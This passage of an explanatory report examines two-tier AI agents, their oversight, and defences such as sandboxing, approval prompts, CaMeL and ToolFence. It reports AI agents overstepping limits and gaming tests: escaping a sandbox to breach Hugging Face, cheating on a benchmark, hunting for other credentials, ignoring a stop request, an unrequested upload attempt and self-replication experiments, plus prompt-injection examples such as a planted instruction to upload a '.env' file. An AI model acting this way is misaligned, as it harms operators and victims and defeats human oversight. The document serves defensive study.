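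There is better evidence that attackers use several models than that they connect them in automated two-tier agents. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports a growing number of attackers who seem to use more than one model. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to refine automated phishing they wanted to run on DeepSeek. In Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025), OpenAI's Ben Nimmo says that attackers' use of its models sometimes gives the company "a glimpse" of what they do elsewhere. OpenAI gets such a glimpse only when the attacker mentions the other work to ChatGPT, and a harness that sends only a short technical question would never include it.

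## Who is in control once the agent can act

A frontier model's plan is only text until the local model turns it into tool calls and the harness runs them. In most designs, the frontier model's provider has no part in those steps. Several parties could still stop a bad action, but each sees only part of what is happening.

### From plan to effect

Suppose the programmer has fixed the invoice code and now asks the agent to email a corrected invoice to every customer the old code overcharged. The agent has a frontier planner, a local executor and the password to the company's mail account.

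1. The frontier model returns a plan that includes the line "email a corrected invoice to each affected customer". The provider could refuse or block the request, but nothing about it looks harmful. Once the plan has gone out, the provider can't take it back.
2. The local model works out which customers are affected. A log gives the date of the fault as 01/03, meaning March 1, and the model reads it as January 3. It could stop and ask the programmer, but it has no sign that anything is wrong.
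3. The harness receives a tool call with several hundred addresses. It could block the call or ask for approval. If no rule limits the number of recipients, it runs the call.
4. The mail service checks the login, which is valid, and sends the emails. It might hold back an unusual burst of mail, but it can't tell that many of these customers paid the right amount.
5. The harness adds the result to the record, and the local model starts the next step. The programmer can stop whatever comes next, but the emails are gone.

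The programmer can interrupt the agent at any point, but only while watching it. At the speeds in the earlier cost example, the local model writes a tool call about every five seconds, not counting the time spent reading results. The agent could make several hundred calls while the programmer takes an hour for lunch.

### What changes from a chatbot

An agent that misreads the date emails the customers before anyone sees the mistake. A chatbot could misread it too, but the programmer would then have to write and send the emails, and would probably wonder why January's customers were on the list.

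The agent also holds credentials, such as passwords and access keys. The mail service sent the emails because the login was valid, regardless of whether a person or a program was using it. The damage an agent can do therefore depends at least as much on its credentials as on its model. An agent is fairly harmless if it can only read a folder of test files, but not if it has a payment key.

Refusals also protect less in an agent than in a chatbot. When a chatbot refuses, the user gets nothing and has to look elsewhere. When an executor refuses, it rejects only one step as the planner worded it, and the harness may try again or ask the planner for another route. Even unaltered local models also differ greatly in how often they refuse. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) instructed Alibaba's open-weight models to break into a test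 server and copy themselves onto it. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, Qwen3.6-27B in 11 of 59, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in none of 31. The wording of the instructions varied, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but they show that an operator can't count on the executor to refuse.

### When the provider cuts off the planner

If the provider closes the operator's account during a job, an agent whose loop runs on the frontier model stops. In the other designs, the harness gets an error instead of advice, and the local model continues with the last plan it received.

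Robot tests by Zhang and colleagues give a rough idea of what an agent can still do after losing its planner. Their local model, given one plan from the cloud and no further help, finished 40% to 71% of its tasks, compared with 80% to 92% for the cloud model. Losing the planner makes an agent less competent but doesn't stop it, so a provider that cuts off access may not prevent harm. The operator can also connect the harness to another planner.

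Other ways of stopping an agent work better, but each leaves something running.

| Action | Who can take it | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the provider account | Provider | Plans and advice | The local loop |
| Revoke a credential | Outside service or operator | Actions that need that login | Everything else |
| Disconnect the machine | Operator or hosting company | Anything online | Work on local files |
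| Shut down the harness | Operator | New tool calls | Jobs already scheduled elsewhere |

Revoking credentials is the most useful of these when the operator is absent or is the problem, because an outside service can do it without access to the agent's machine.

### Stale plans and endless loops

A plan that was correct when the planner wrote it can be wrong a minute later. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a robot that accidentally moves the object it is supposed to pick up. Its next grasp fails, but the camera image looks much the same as before, so the robot may try the same grasp again. Similarly, a software agent can retry opening a file under its old name after another program has renamed it.

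In one system they tested, the cloud model rewrote the plan after failures while the local model kept acting. Compared with the local model following one fixed plan, this system finished 12 more of the 120 Habitat tasks, 15 more of 80 on EmbodiedBench and 8 more of 80 on VLABench. When the cloud model chose every action, it finished a further 21, 17 and 3. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. But on the first two benchmarks, rewriting the plan closed no more than about half of the gap between following a fixed plan and having the cloud model choose every action. The local model's inability to carry out a good plan therefore seems to have caused much of the trouble.

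Constantly consulting the planner also slows the agent down. On the Habitat tasks, the typical time between actions was 0.8 seconds with the local model and 4.6 seconds with the cloud model. That delay doesn't matter when an agent is handling an invoice, but it may leave a robot acting on an outdated view of the room.

An agent that doesn't recognise a failure can repeat it indefinitely. Ellis complained of such loops in local models, where they are easier to overlook than on a hosted service. A hosted agent stuck in a loop runs up a bill and eventually hits a spending limit, but a local one uses only electricity and can run all weekend unless the harness limits the number of attempts. The loop mostly wastes time if the agent is rereading a file, but it may cause the operator serious problems if the agent is sending a payment.

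### The Qwen model that tried to upload a file

An operator can plan for bad judgement and loops more easily than for a downloaded model that does something with no apparent connection to its task. On October 26, 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported such a case in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*.

Cohere was testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Alibaba had released in August, on a Microsoft benchmark for agents that do a security analyst's job. The model was asked to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had and read its network settings. It then tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing. Just before this, it had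 written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools.

The upload failed because Cohere's sandbox (an isolated test environment) had no internet connection. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct rule. The model only wrote the command, and the harness ran it, as Bartlett (2026) points out in *Your local model can't reach the internet. Its tools can*. In a chat window with no tools, the same model could only have printed the command.

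#### How much the case proves

Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Most outside researchers favoured the second explanation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), which draws on reporting by TechCrunch. Developers train agents in simulated computer systems, where a model can pick up habits that make no sense elsewhere. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang said the company had seen strange habits in its own models too.

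The content of the upload supports the innocent explanation, because a placeholder string is of no use to a spy. The destination does too, since Le Recul's *Qwen a tenté un envoi vers Pékin pendant un test de sécurité* (2026) reports that the storage address did not exist. But someone else could register the address and receive whatever a model sent there.

In follow-up tests, Cohere wrote the beginning of a command and let the model complete it. In 23% to 36% of completions, the model tried to contact an address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. In another test, a small addition to the command raised the share of completions containing a web address from 4% to 92%. Critics objected that this steered the model towards the behaviour. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what Qwen does unprompted, although the original attempt happened without such help.

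Cohere puts the natural rate at fewer than one call in 100,000. Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reports the company's calculation that a service handling ten million agent actions a week could see as many as 100 attempts. At the same rate, the programmer's agent, which makes perhaps 200 calls a day, would make at most one attempt every 500 days on average. An estimate this low rests on very few events, so the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower, and it may differ for other kinds of work.

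After developers asked for evidence, Cohere published the raw records and a script for repeating the test, so others can check its account. One early sceptic who read the records found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor. Alibaba had not commented by October 27, when KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) reported over three million downloads of the model. Cohere benefits from the alarm because it sells its own models to businesses and governments that worry about Chinese ones. Whatever Cohere's motive, running a model locally keeps data on the machine only if the agent's tools can't send it elsewhere.

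### The breach of Hugging Face

The Qwen upload was a single action, and it was blocked. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. These were not two-tier agents, and OpenAI ran both the models and the machines they worked on, but the case is still the best evidence of how capable agents behave when nobody stops them and of who notices.

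#### What happened

OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a hard test of hacking skill, on several models with reduced safeguards. The main one was an internal research model never intended for release. The agents had no direct internet access and were supposed to work separately. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the agents found previously unknown flaws in a shared software service, used it to reach the internet and turned it into a message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between July 7 and 13.

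The agents were looking for answers to the test. On July 10 they found Hugging Face passwords that users had accidentally exposed online. Over the next two days they ran code on dozens of the company's servers, collected more credentials and copied a limited amount of private data. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* notes that the agents relied mostly on exposed credentials once they could run code.

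Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's security alert came on July 19, the same day agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. The company connected the activity to the Hugging Face breach the next day. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on July 21.

#### What followed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

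Hugging Face needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the agents had done. It first tried hosted frontier models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would normally have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. Hugging Face now advises other organisations to have a capable local model ready before an attack, but says this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

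That advice is sound, though few organisations have the hardware to run GLM-5.2. In AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), the analyst Shrenik Kothari argues for giving verified defenders more access instead of removing the safeguards. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme only after the attack.

OpenAI withdrew the research model from use, delayed its largest planned training run and now requires automated monitoring of tests like this one. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

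#### Who could have stopped it

OpenAI was the provider, the operator and the owner of the harness, so it could have stopped the agents at almost every step. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The staff who handled an outage in early July didn't know how significant this was and restarted the tests after repairs. OpenAI wasn't running its current monitoring system on these tests, but says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

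In a test built after the incident, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when OpenAI used ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions. Someone who builds a two-tier agent at home has no security team and gets none of that protection unless they write it themselves.

Many of the agents failed to give up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. Most of the agents had already obtained a correct answer by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed that the scoring system also checked their method. A strong agent that gets stuck can therefore be harmful, because it may look for a way round the restrictions instead of repeating itself as a weak one does.

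OpenAI commissioned an outside investigation but limited it to July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, so they can't say much about how the behaviour developed during training. The incident was extreme but not unique. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports. These cases don't show how common such behaviour is, because nobody knows how many agent runs they came from.

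### Prompt injection and borrowed authority

During the breach, one agent recognised that it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Other agents read the same board and declined to take part.

This resembles prompt injection, although the agent that wrote the message wasn't trying to deceive anyone. In both cases, the model has to work out from the text alone which parts carry authority. A customer's reply to the invoice agent might contain a line telling the agent to send the whole customer list to a new address. A chatbot that followed this instruction would give the programmer a strange answer, but the agent has the mail password and can send the list.

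The open-weight model GLM-5.2 resisted such attacks fairly well in CAISI's tests, but it runs on data-centre hardware, so those results are weak evidence about a model that fits on a desktop. Narayan and colleagues found that small models lose track of long texts and of instructions with several parts. Such models also seem likely to be worse at remembering who wrote what, but that is an inference from other tasks and isn't based on measured attack success rates.

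An attacker who knows which open-weight model an agent uses can download the same model and test attacks in private until one works. With a hosted model, the provider might notice the repeated attempts.

In a two-tier agent, planted text can also influence the local model through the planner. The local model reads a poisoned page and includes its claims in a summary for the planner. The planner never sees the page, so it may accept the claims and write a plan around them. The local model then receives the attacker's idea as a step in that plan. This makes it more likely to follow the idea, since the executors tested by Liu and colleagues were more compliant when told that a planner had approved the task.

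A frontier planner that receives the full record may also detect a planted instruction that the local model missed, and tell the local model to stop. This works only if the local model consults the planner before it acts, which a hijacked model can't be relied on to do.

### Agents that outlast their operators

The most serious concern is an agent that keeps running after its operator loses control of it, obtains computers and money by itself, and makes copies faster than people can remove them. A hosted model can't easily do this alone because its weights stay on the provider's servers, whereas an open-weight model can copy its weights to other machines.

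#### What models can do in tests

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether an agent could break into another computer and set up a working copy of itself there. The newest open-weight models they tried often succeeded. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Working copies / runs | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0 / 25 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 / 31 | 13 |
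| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 / 47 | 19 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 / 48 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 / 36 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 / 36 | 81 |

With so few runs, the true rate for Qwen3.6-27B could be between about 22% and 47%. The trend across models is clearer, since Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, scored 6% on the same test and Opus 4.6 scored 81% nine months later. If open-weight models continue to trail the frontier by several months, some released since this test could probably do much better than Qwen's 33%.

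The two hosted models couldn't copy their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. Those runs are close to the case of a frontier planner paired with a local open-weight model. The break-in and installation succeeded about four times as often when Claude was in charge as when Qwen was, though the harnesses also differed. The copy left on the target machine had only Qwen's abilities. Such a copy could use a frontier planner only through an account, which a provider can close.

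Copies could also make further copies. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three others, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. A person gave it one instruction at the start, and the researchers ended the experiment after the third copy.

#### Reasons for doubt

The targets were easy, each with a single, simple flaw and no defences. The researchers also supplied machines with data-centre chips that could run a copy, and most computers on the internet have no such chip. A copy also has to transfer tens of gigabytes of weights and then use an expensive processor continuously, which the owner may well notice.

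One successful copy is also much less than a growing population. Suppose each copy attacks *m* suitable machines before someone shuts it down, and succeeds on each with probability *p*. The average number of successors is

R = m × p,

and the population grows only if R is above 1. In the tests with Qwen3.5-122B, existing copies made new ones in 9% of attempts at the second step and 6% at the third. At those rates, each copy would need to attack about 11 to 17 suitable machines before anyone removed it. At the 33% that Qwen3.6-27B achieved from its first machine, it would need just over three. Real targets would lower *p*, and a defender who reacts quickly lowers *m*.

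Older evaluations found other obstacles. *RepliBench* (Black and colleagues, 2025), which split the problem into 86 smaller tasks, found that frontier models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up agents that would last. AISI's results from late 2025 were similar. Models were best at obtaining computers and money, and worst at copying themselves and keeping their access. At the time, AISI judged that self-replication was unlikely to succeed in real conditions, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. These findings are about a year old, and Palisade's test shows rapid progress on one of the steps that models used to fail. That test didn't cover whether a copy could survive for weeks or pay for its own hardware.

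All these tests also measured whether a model can replicate when told to, not whether it would try on its own. Air and colleagues cite experiments by Meinke and others (2024) in which frontier models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that they would be replaced. The Hugging Face breach is stronger evidence, because no person told those agents to collect passwords or take over servers. However, they did it to pass a test, not to survive, and OpenAI could stop the test runs because they were on its own machines. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, still called the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence).

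A person could also start such an agent deliberately, in which case the model would not need a motive of its own. An unrestricted model would not refuse, and the operator could choose the first targets and pay for the first machines. The agent could then spread without further help, as existing computer worms already do. For now, a program that needs a large model and a powerful chip probably wouldn't spread better than a small one that needs neither, except in networks with many suitable machines, such as data centres.

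An agent can also be left without anyone in control even if no one hacks it. Someone rents a server, starts an agent with valid credentials and then forgets about it or loses access. The agent continues to send emails or place orders until the rent runs out, a password expires or a customer complains. The company that owns the server can shut it down, but only if someone tells the company which server the agent is running on.

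Copies on hacked machines would be much harder to remove. Each has its own weights and harness, so shutting down the original would not stop the others. The four machines in Palisade's experiment were in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the researchers expect an agent to cross borders as easily as it moves between neighbouring machines, while the people trying to stop it would have to deal with a different legal system in each country.

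## Containing the agent on the operator's machine

Both models in a two-tier agent make mistakes, and an attacker can mislead either one with planted text. An operator can limit the damage with ordinary software controls, most of them older than language models, that work the same way whatever the models write.

### Isolation

A container gives a program its own view of the disk and network but shares the host's operating system. A virtual machine runs a separate operating system, which is a stronger barrier but takes more memory. Either can confine the agent to one project folder, so a mistaken delete command can't reach the rest of the disk.

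Memory is scarce on a machine that also runs a local model, so Winkler, in *The Sandboxed Local Agent*, avoids both and confines the agent with Seatbelt, a part of macOS that restricts what a program can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* notes that operating-system limits also cover every script the agent starts, which a harness that checks only its own commands would miss. The model can stay outside the sandbox because it acts only through the agent's tools.

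A sandbox doesn't protect what is inside it. A coding agent needs to change the project folder, so it can also damage the code there. The sandbox itself may also have flaws. Winkler found a security problem or an awkward design in every tool considered for the job, and the agents in the July breach escaped through a previously unknown flaw.

### Network access

The safest setting blocks all outgoing connections except those to a short list of addresses. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to test them, considers this mandatory for agents. The block keeps a hijacked agent from sending out passwords or giving an attacker remote control of the machine. Anthropic says it works only when combined with limits on file access, because an agent that can change any file can escape the sandbox and restore its network access.

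Limiting the agent's network access to a list of allowed sites is inconvenient. A coding agent often needs to download software packages or read documentation, so the operator has to maintain the list. A two-tier agent also has to reach the frontier model's provider. The harness can make that connection from outside the sandbox, where the agent's tools can't use it.

Anthropic warns that data could leak through any address on the list. A code-sharing site, for example, accepts uploads to an attacker's account as well as to the programmer's. A block can also fail without warning. Bartlett tried two Linux settings that should have cut a test agent off from the internet, but neither did. A later firewall rule stopped the agent but disrupted other users' connections for about six hours before Bartlett noticed. Bartlett recommends trying one connection from inside the sandbox before trusting the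 settings. In Cohere's test of Qwen, the upload failed because a block worked.

### Credentials

An agent should have only the access its task needs, and only until the task ends. A stolen password that can only read one test database does little harm, and if it expires after an hour, the thief can't use it for long. In May 2026, the US cyber defence agency CISA, the NSA and agencies in four allied countries published guidance on agents (CISA, 2026). CyberScoop reports that the guidance recommends short-lived credentials, and a verified identity for each agent so that outside services can tell agents apart.

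Narrow credentials take time to set up, and a job stops if its credential expires partway through. They also don't prevent misuse within their scope. The agent that emailed invoices to the wrong customers needed permission to send email, so it could have made the same mistake with a password that expired after an hour.

An agent may also find other credentials on the machine. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that was refused access partway through a task and began searching settings files for other access keys. An agent given narrow credentials therefore also needs to be isolated from any broader ones on the machine.

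### Human approval

The May guidance recommends that a person approve high-impact actions, and that the system's designers, not the agent, choose which actions those are. Approval can stop almost any mistake, but only if the person reads the request and understands what the action will do.

#### What people approve

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show whether users would catch a dangerous one. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

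The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic sells the automated alternative it compared them with. But developers describe similar habits. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% approved by default. Among 16 people screened for the study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of the prompts.

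People did better in Yan's 2026 study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the extra actions. The prompts were in plain language, and more than a third were for something the user hadn't asked for, which probably kept people alert. Some of the extra actions were also harmless or welcome. For example, 88% of these participants allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, while 35% allowed the assistant to read private messages.

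Other participants wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They blocked only about 40% of the overreach. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

Some approval prompts don't give people enough information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the effect clear. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the danger may also come from a combination of steps. Reading a customer list and sending an email can each be reasonable,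 but together they can leak the list.

It seems to help when the agent asks for approval less often and about bigger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown, compared with 3% of individual requests. A two-tier agent with a remote planner already produces a plan, so showing it to the operator takes little extra work. Reviewing the plan wouldn't have prevented the invoice mistake, though, because the plan itself was correct.

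#### Automated review

A model can also review tool calls. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reads the user's messages and the proposed tool call, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results, so neither can influence its decision. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the 1,053-person study. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so adding their decisions would have raised the rate to 89.6%.

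In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary tool calls, which averages nearly one blocked call in a 200-call job and usually leads only to a retry.

In a two-tier agent, it is hard to decide where to run the reviewer. A hosted reviewer would receive every tool call it checks, which gives up much of the privacy of working locally, while a small local one would probably miss more problems. The reviewer also needs access to the user's request. The planner's instructions look like the user's to an executor, so any task the planner hands over seems authorised. For this reason, Anthropic also runs its check when one agent delegates work to another.

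### Fixed rules for tool calls

A fixed rule applies the same way on the two-hundredth call as on the first. For example, a limit of ten recipients per email would have stopped the invoice mistake regardless of how the local model interpreted the date. Writing the rules takes work, though, and strict ones block some legitimate steps.

Rules that check too little can let attacks through. For example, if a user asks an agent to pay a bill and a planted message gives a different account number, a rule that checks only whether the payment tool is allowed won't stop the payment. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a system that also checks where each value came from, whether the call fits the current stage of the task, and how often the agent has already made it. A language model turns the user's request into rules, and ordinary software enforces them. The table shows the results on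 simulated banking tasks as each check was added.

| Checks in force | Unauthorised calls let through (%) |
|---|---|
| Tool name only | 89.3 |
| Plus the source of each value | 84.5 |
| Plus the stage of the task | 45.2 |
| Plus a limit on repeated use | 6.0 |

Every version let through all the legitimate calls. The source check made little difference in this test, mainly because Li and colleagues added many calls that came at the wrong stage or repeated an earlier one. In a different test, removing the checks on values raised the share of attacks that succeeded from 5.1% to 24.0%.

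Limits also have to cover totals. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested an attack that split a payment into small pieces, which always succeeded without an overall limit and never succeeded with one.

### Logs and a stop control

Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to ask for confirmation before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox without asking, and did not stop when told to. A typed "stop" is only more text for the model to interpret, so a reliable stop control ends the agent's processes and revokes its credentials without involving the model.

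The control and the log of tool calls have to be somewhere the agent can't change them, such as another user account or another machine. Auto mode's default rules block attempts to turn off logging, edit the agent's own permissions or schedule programs to run later. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness prompts a person to take over. If nobody is there, it ends the process.

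Stopping an agent abruptly can leave work half done, such as a database with only some of its records updated. Logs fill up with private data that the operator then has to protect, and they prevent nothing unless someone reads them or software raises an alarm.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

The measures so far limit what a hijacked agent can do. Another approach keeps planted text from reaching the model that chooses the actions. In the dual-model pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model that has no tools.

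CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, turns this pattern into a working system.

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a program.
2. The harness runs the program. When a step depends on understanding an email or a web page, the program asks the quarantined model and stores the answer without showing it to the privileged model.
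3. The harness records where each stored value came from.
4. Before each tool call, it checks those origins against the operator's rules, which might forbid sending private data to an address found in an email.

The cloud-written programs described earlier work much like this but don't track where values come from.

CaMeL guarantees that planted text can't add a tool call to the program, but the program can still produce wrong answers. If a forged invoice causes the quarantined model to report a total of $9,000 instead of $900, the program continues with the wrong number. Planted text can also affect which of the program's existing branches runs.

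#### What the protection costs

Li and colleagues compared CaMeL with ToolFence on several models. The results below are for Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model that an operator could run on a private server. The short attacks come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, and the long ones come from AgentLAB, which spreads each attack over many steps.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed (%) | Short attacks that succeeded (%) | Long attacks that succeeded (%) |
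|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 15.5 | 82.1 |
| CaMeL | 37.1 | 0.0 | 40.2 |
| ToolFence | 57.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 |

With CaMeL, this model successfully completed over a third fewer tasks. In a separate measurement, tasks took about 13 times as long with CaMeL and 1.6 times as long with ToolFence. These figures come from the developers of ToolFence, a rival to CaMeL. Neither defence is close to adequate against long attacks.

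CaMeL should reduce task success less when the planner is stronger. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL lowered success on a set of professional tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. A two-tier agent would use a frontier model as its planner, so its loss may be closer to the smaller figure. However, both studies used the same model for planning and reading, so neither tested a frontier planner paired with a local model.

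#### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL protects a single agent, and its guarantee can fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A database entry contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent never read the entry, but its program pasted the summary into a message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request and emailed the data out.

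A planner-executor team has the same weakness if the planner's messages include text that the executor found. Multi-CaMeL solves this by sending instructions and data separately. The instructions must not depend on any tool result, and the receiving planner never reads the data.

On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without protection, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. The 12.9% is an average across models with very different results. Without protection, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5, though stronger attacks might well have worked on GPT-5.5.

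#### A small local model as the reader

The quarantined role suits a local model because private text then stays on the operator's machine. Small models seem accurate enough for it. In the cloud-written programs that Radovič and colleagues tested, a two-billion-parameter model gave the same answer as a nine-billion-parameter one on 91.6% of short, structured questions. When the larger model answered twice, its two answers matched on 97.0%. A 0.8-billion-parameter model did markedly worse.

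These tests measured accuracy on ordinary text, not resistance to planted instructions, and Debenedetti and colleagues evaluated CaMeL only with cloud models. A small model used as the reader may be more likely to follow planted instructions. The harness can limit the consequences by restricting the reader's output to a number, a date or a choice from a list, since none of these can contain an instruction.

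Error messages are a less obvious way for text to reach the planner. Radovič and colleagues examined 2,917 error reports that failed programs sent to the planner and found that 12 contained text from the user's messages, notes or files. This is a small privacy leak, and a sentence planted in one of those sources could reach the planner the same way.

### A malicious instruction in a project file

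Suppose the programmer again asks the agent to fix the failing invoice tests. The local model runs the loop and sends the frontier advisor only short descriptions. It reads a file from a package written by a stranger, which contains an instruction for AI agents to post the project's ".env" file, where programmers often keep passwords, to a web address "for validation". Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows* lists other places where such instructions can be hidden, including proposed code changes and the files that tell coding agents how to behave.

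The local model acts on the planted sentence and writes a tool call to upload the passwords. The table compares this with a second attack, in which the planted sentence is a request for a harmful change to the invoice code.

| Layer | Upload of passwords | Harmful change to the code |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor, short description | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |
| Isolation | Doesn't stop it, because the file is in the project | Doesn't stop it, because the agent may edit the project |
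| Approval prompt | Stops it if the programmer reads carefully | Often no prompt for edits inside the project |
| Fixed rule on destinations | Stops it if the rule covers every tool that can connect | Doesn't stop it |
| Network block | Stops it | Doesn't stop it |
| Narrow credentials | Make the stolen passwords less useful | Don't stop it |
| Log | Shows what happened | Shows what happened |

The network block is the most reliable protection against the upload, because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising the attack. The approval prompt is much weaker. Judging by the result for Anthropic's testers, the programmer would have about a one in twenty chance of catching the attack if this were the sixtieth prompt of the day. A rule that allows any Python command would not stop the upload, since a Python script can upload a file.

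None of these layers prevents the harmful edit, which looks just like the work the programmer asked for. The best remaining defence is for someone to read the changes before the new code goes into use. CaMeL would block the upload because the planner's program would not include one. But CaMeL suits software repair poorly, since a planner that can't read the code has trouble deciding how to fix it.

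The attacker could also use the planted sentence to tell the agent to include the passwords in its next question to the advisor. The network block wouldn't stop this, because it has to allow that connection. The passwords would go to the provider instead of the attacker, but the programmer should still replace them.

### An operator who intends harm

These measures protect a careful operator from accidents and intruders, but they do not restrain an operator who wants the agent to do harm, because that person controls the harness, the sandbox, the rules and the log. Removing a rule takes no technical skill because the harness has settings for it. People with no bad intentions also do this routinely, and Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off.

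The measures can restrict someone who uses the agent but doesn't administer it. A company can lock the settings on its employees' machines, and an employee who wants to misuse the agent then has to get around them. On a privately owned computer, the user and the administrator are usually the same person, and then only parties outside the machine can refuse an action. For example, a bank can reject a payment, or a mail service can limit how many messages an account sends.

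## Who is responsible under law and policy

When an operator intends harm, only other people can restrain them, and many of those people rely on the law. Suppose a French company runs an agent that maintains its customers' software. A Chinese firm developed the local model, a hobbyist removed its refusals, and an American website hosts the altered copy. An American company provides the planner as a hosted model. If the agent breaks into somebody's server, a court or regulator could seek to hold any of these five parties responsible.

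Ordinary law covers some of the harm these agents can cause. Breaking into a computer is a crime whichever tool a person uses, and victims can often sue a business whose carelessness harmed them. But these laws mostly apply after the damage is done. Laws written for AI models try to prevent harm, and they apply mainly to the companies that develop the models.

| Party | EU AI Act | US state laws on frontier models |
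|---|---|---|
| Open-weight developer | A copyright policy and a summary of training data; testing and incident reports for the most advanced models | Safety reports, if the model is large enough |
| Person who altered the model | Usually none | Usually none |
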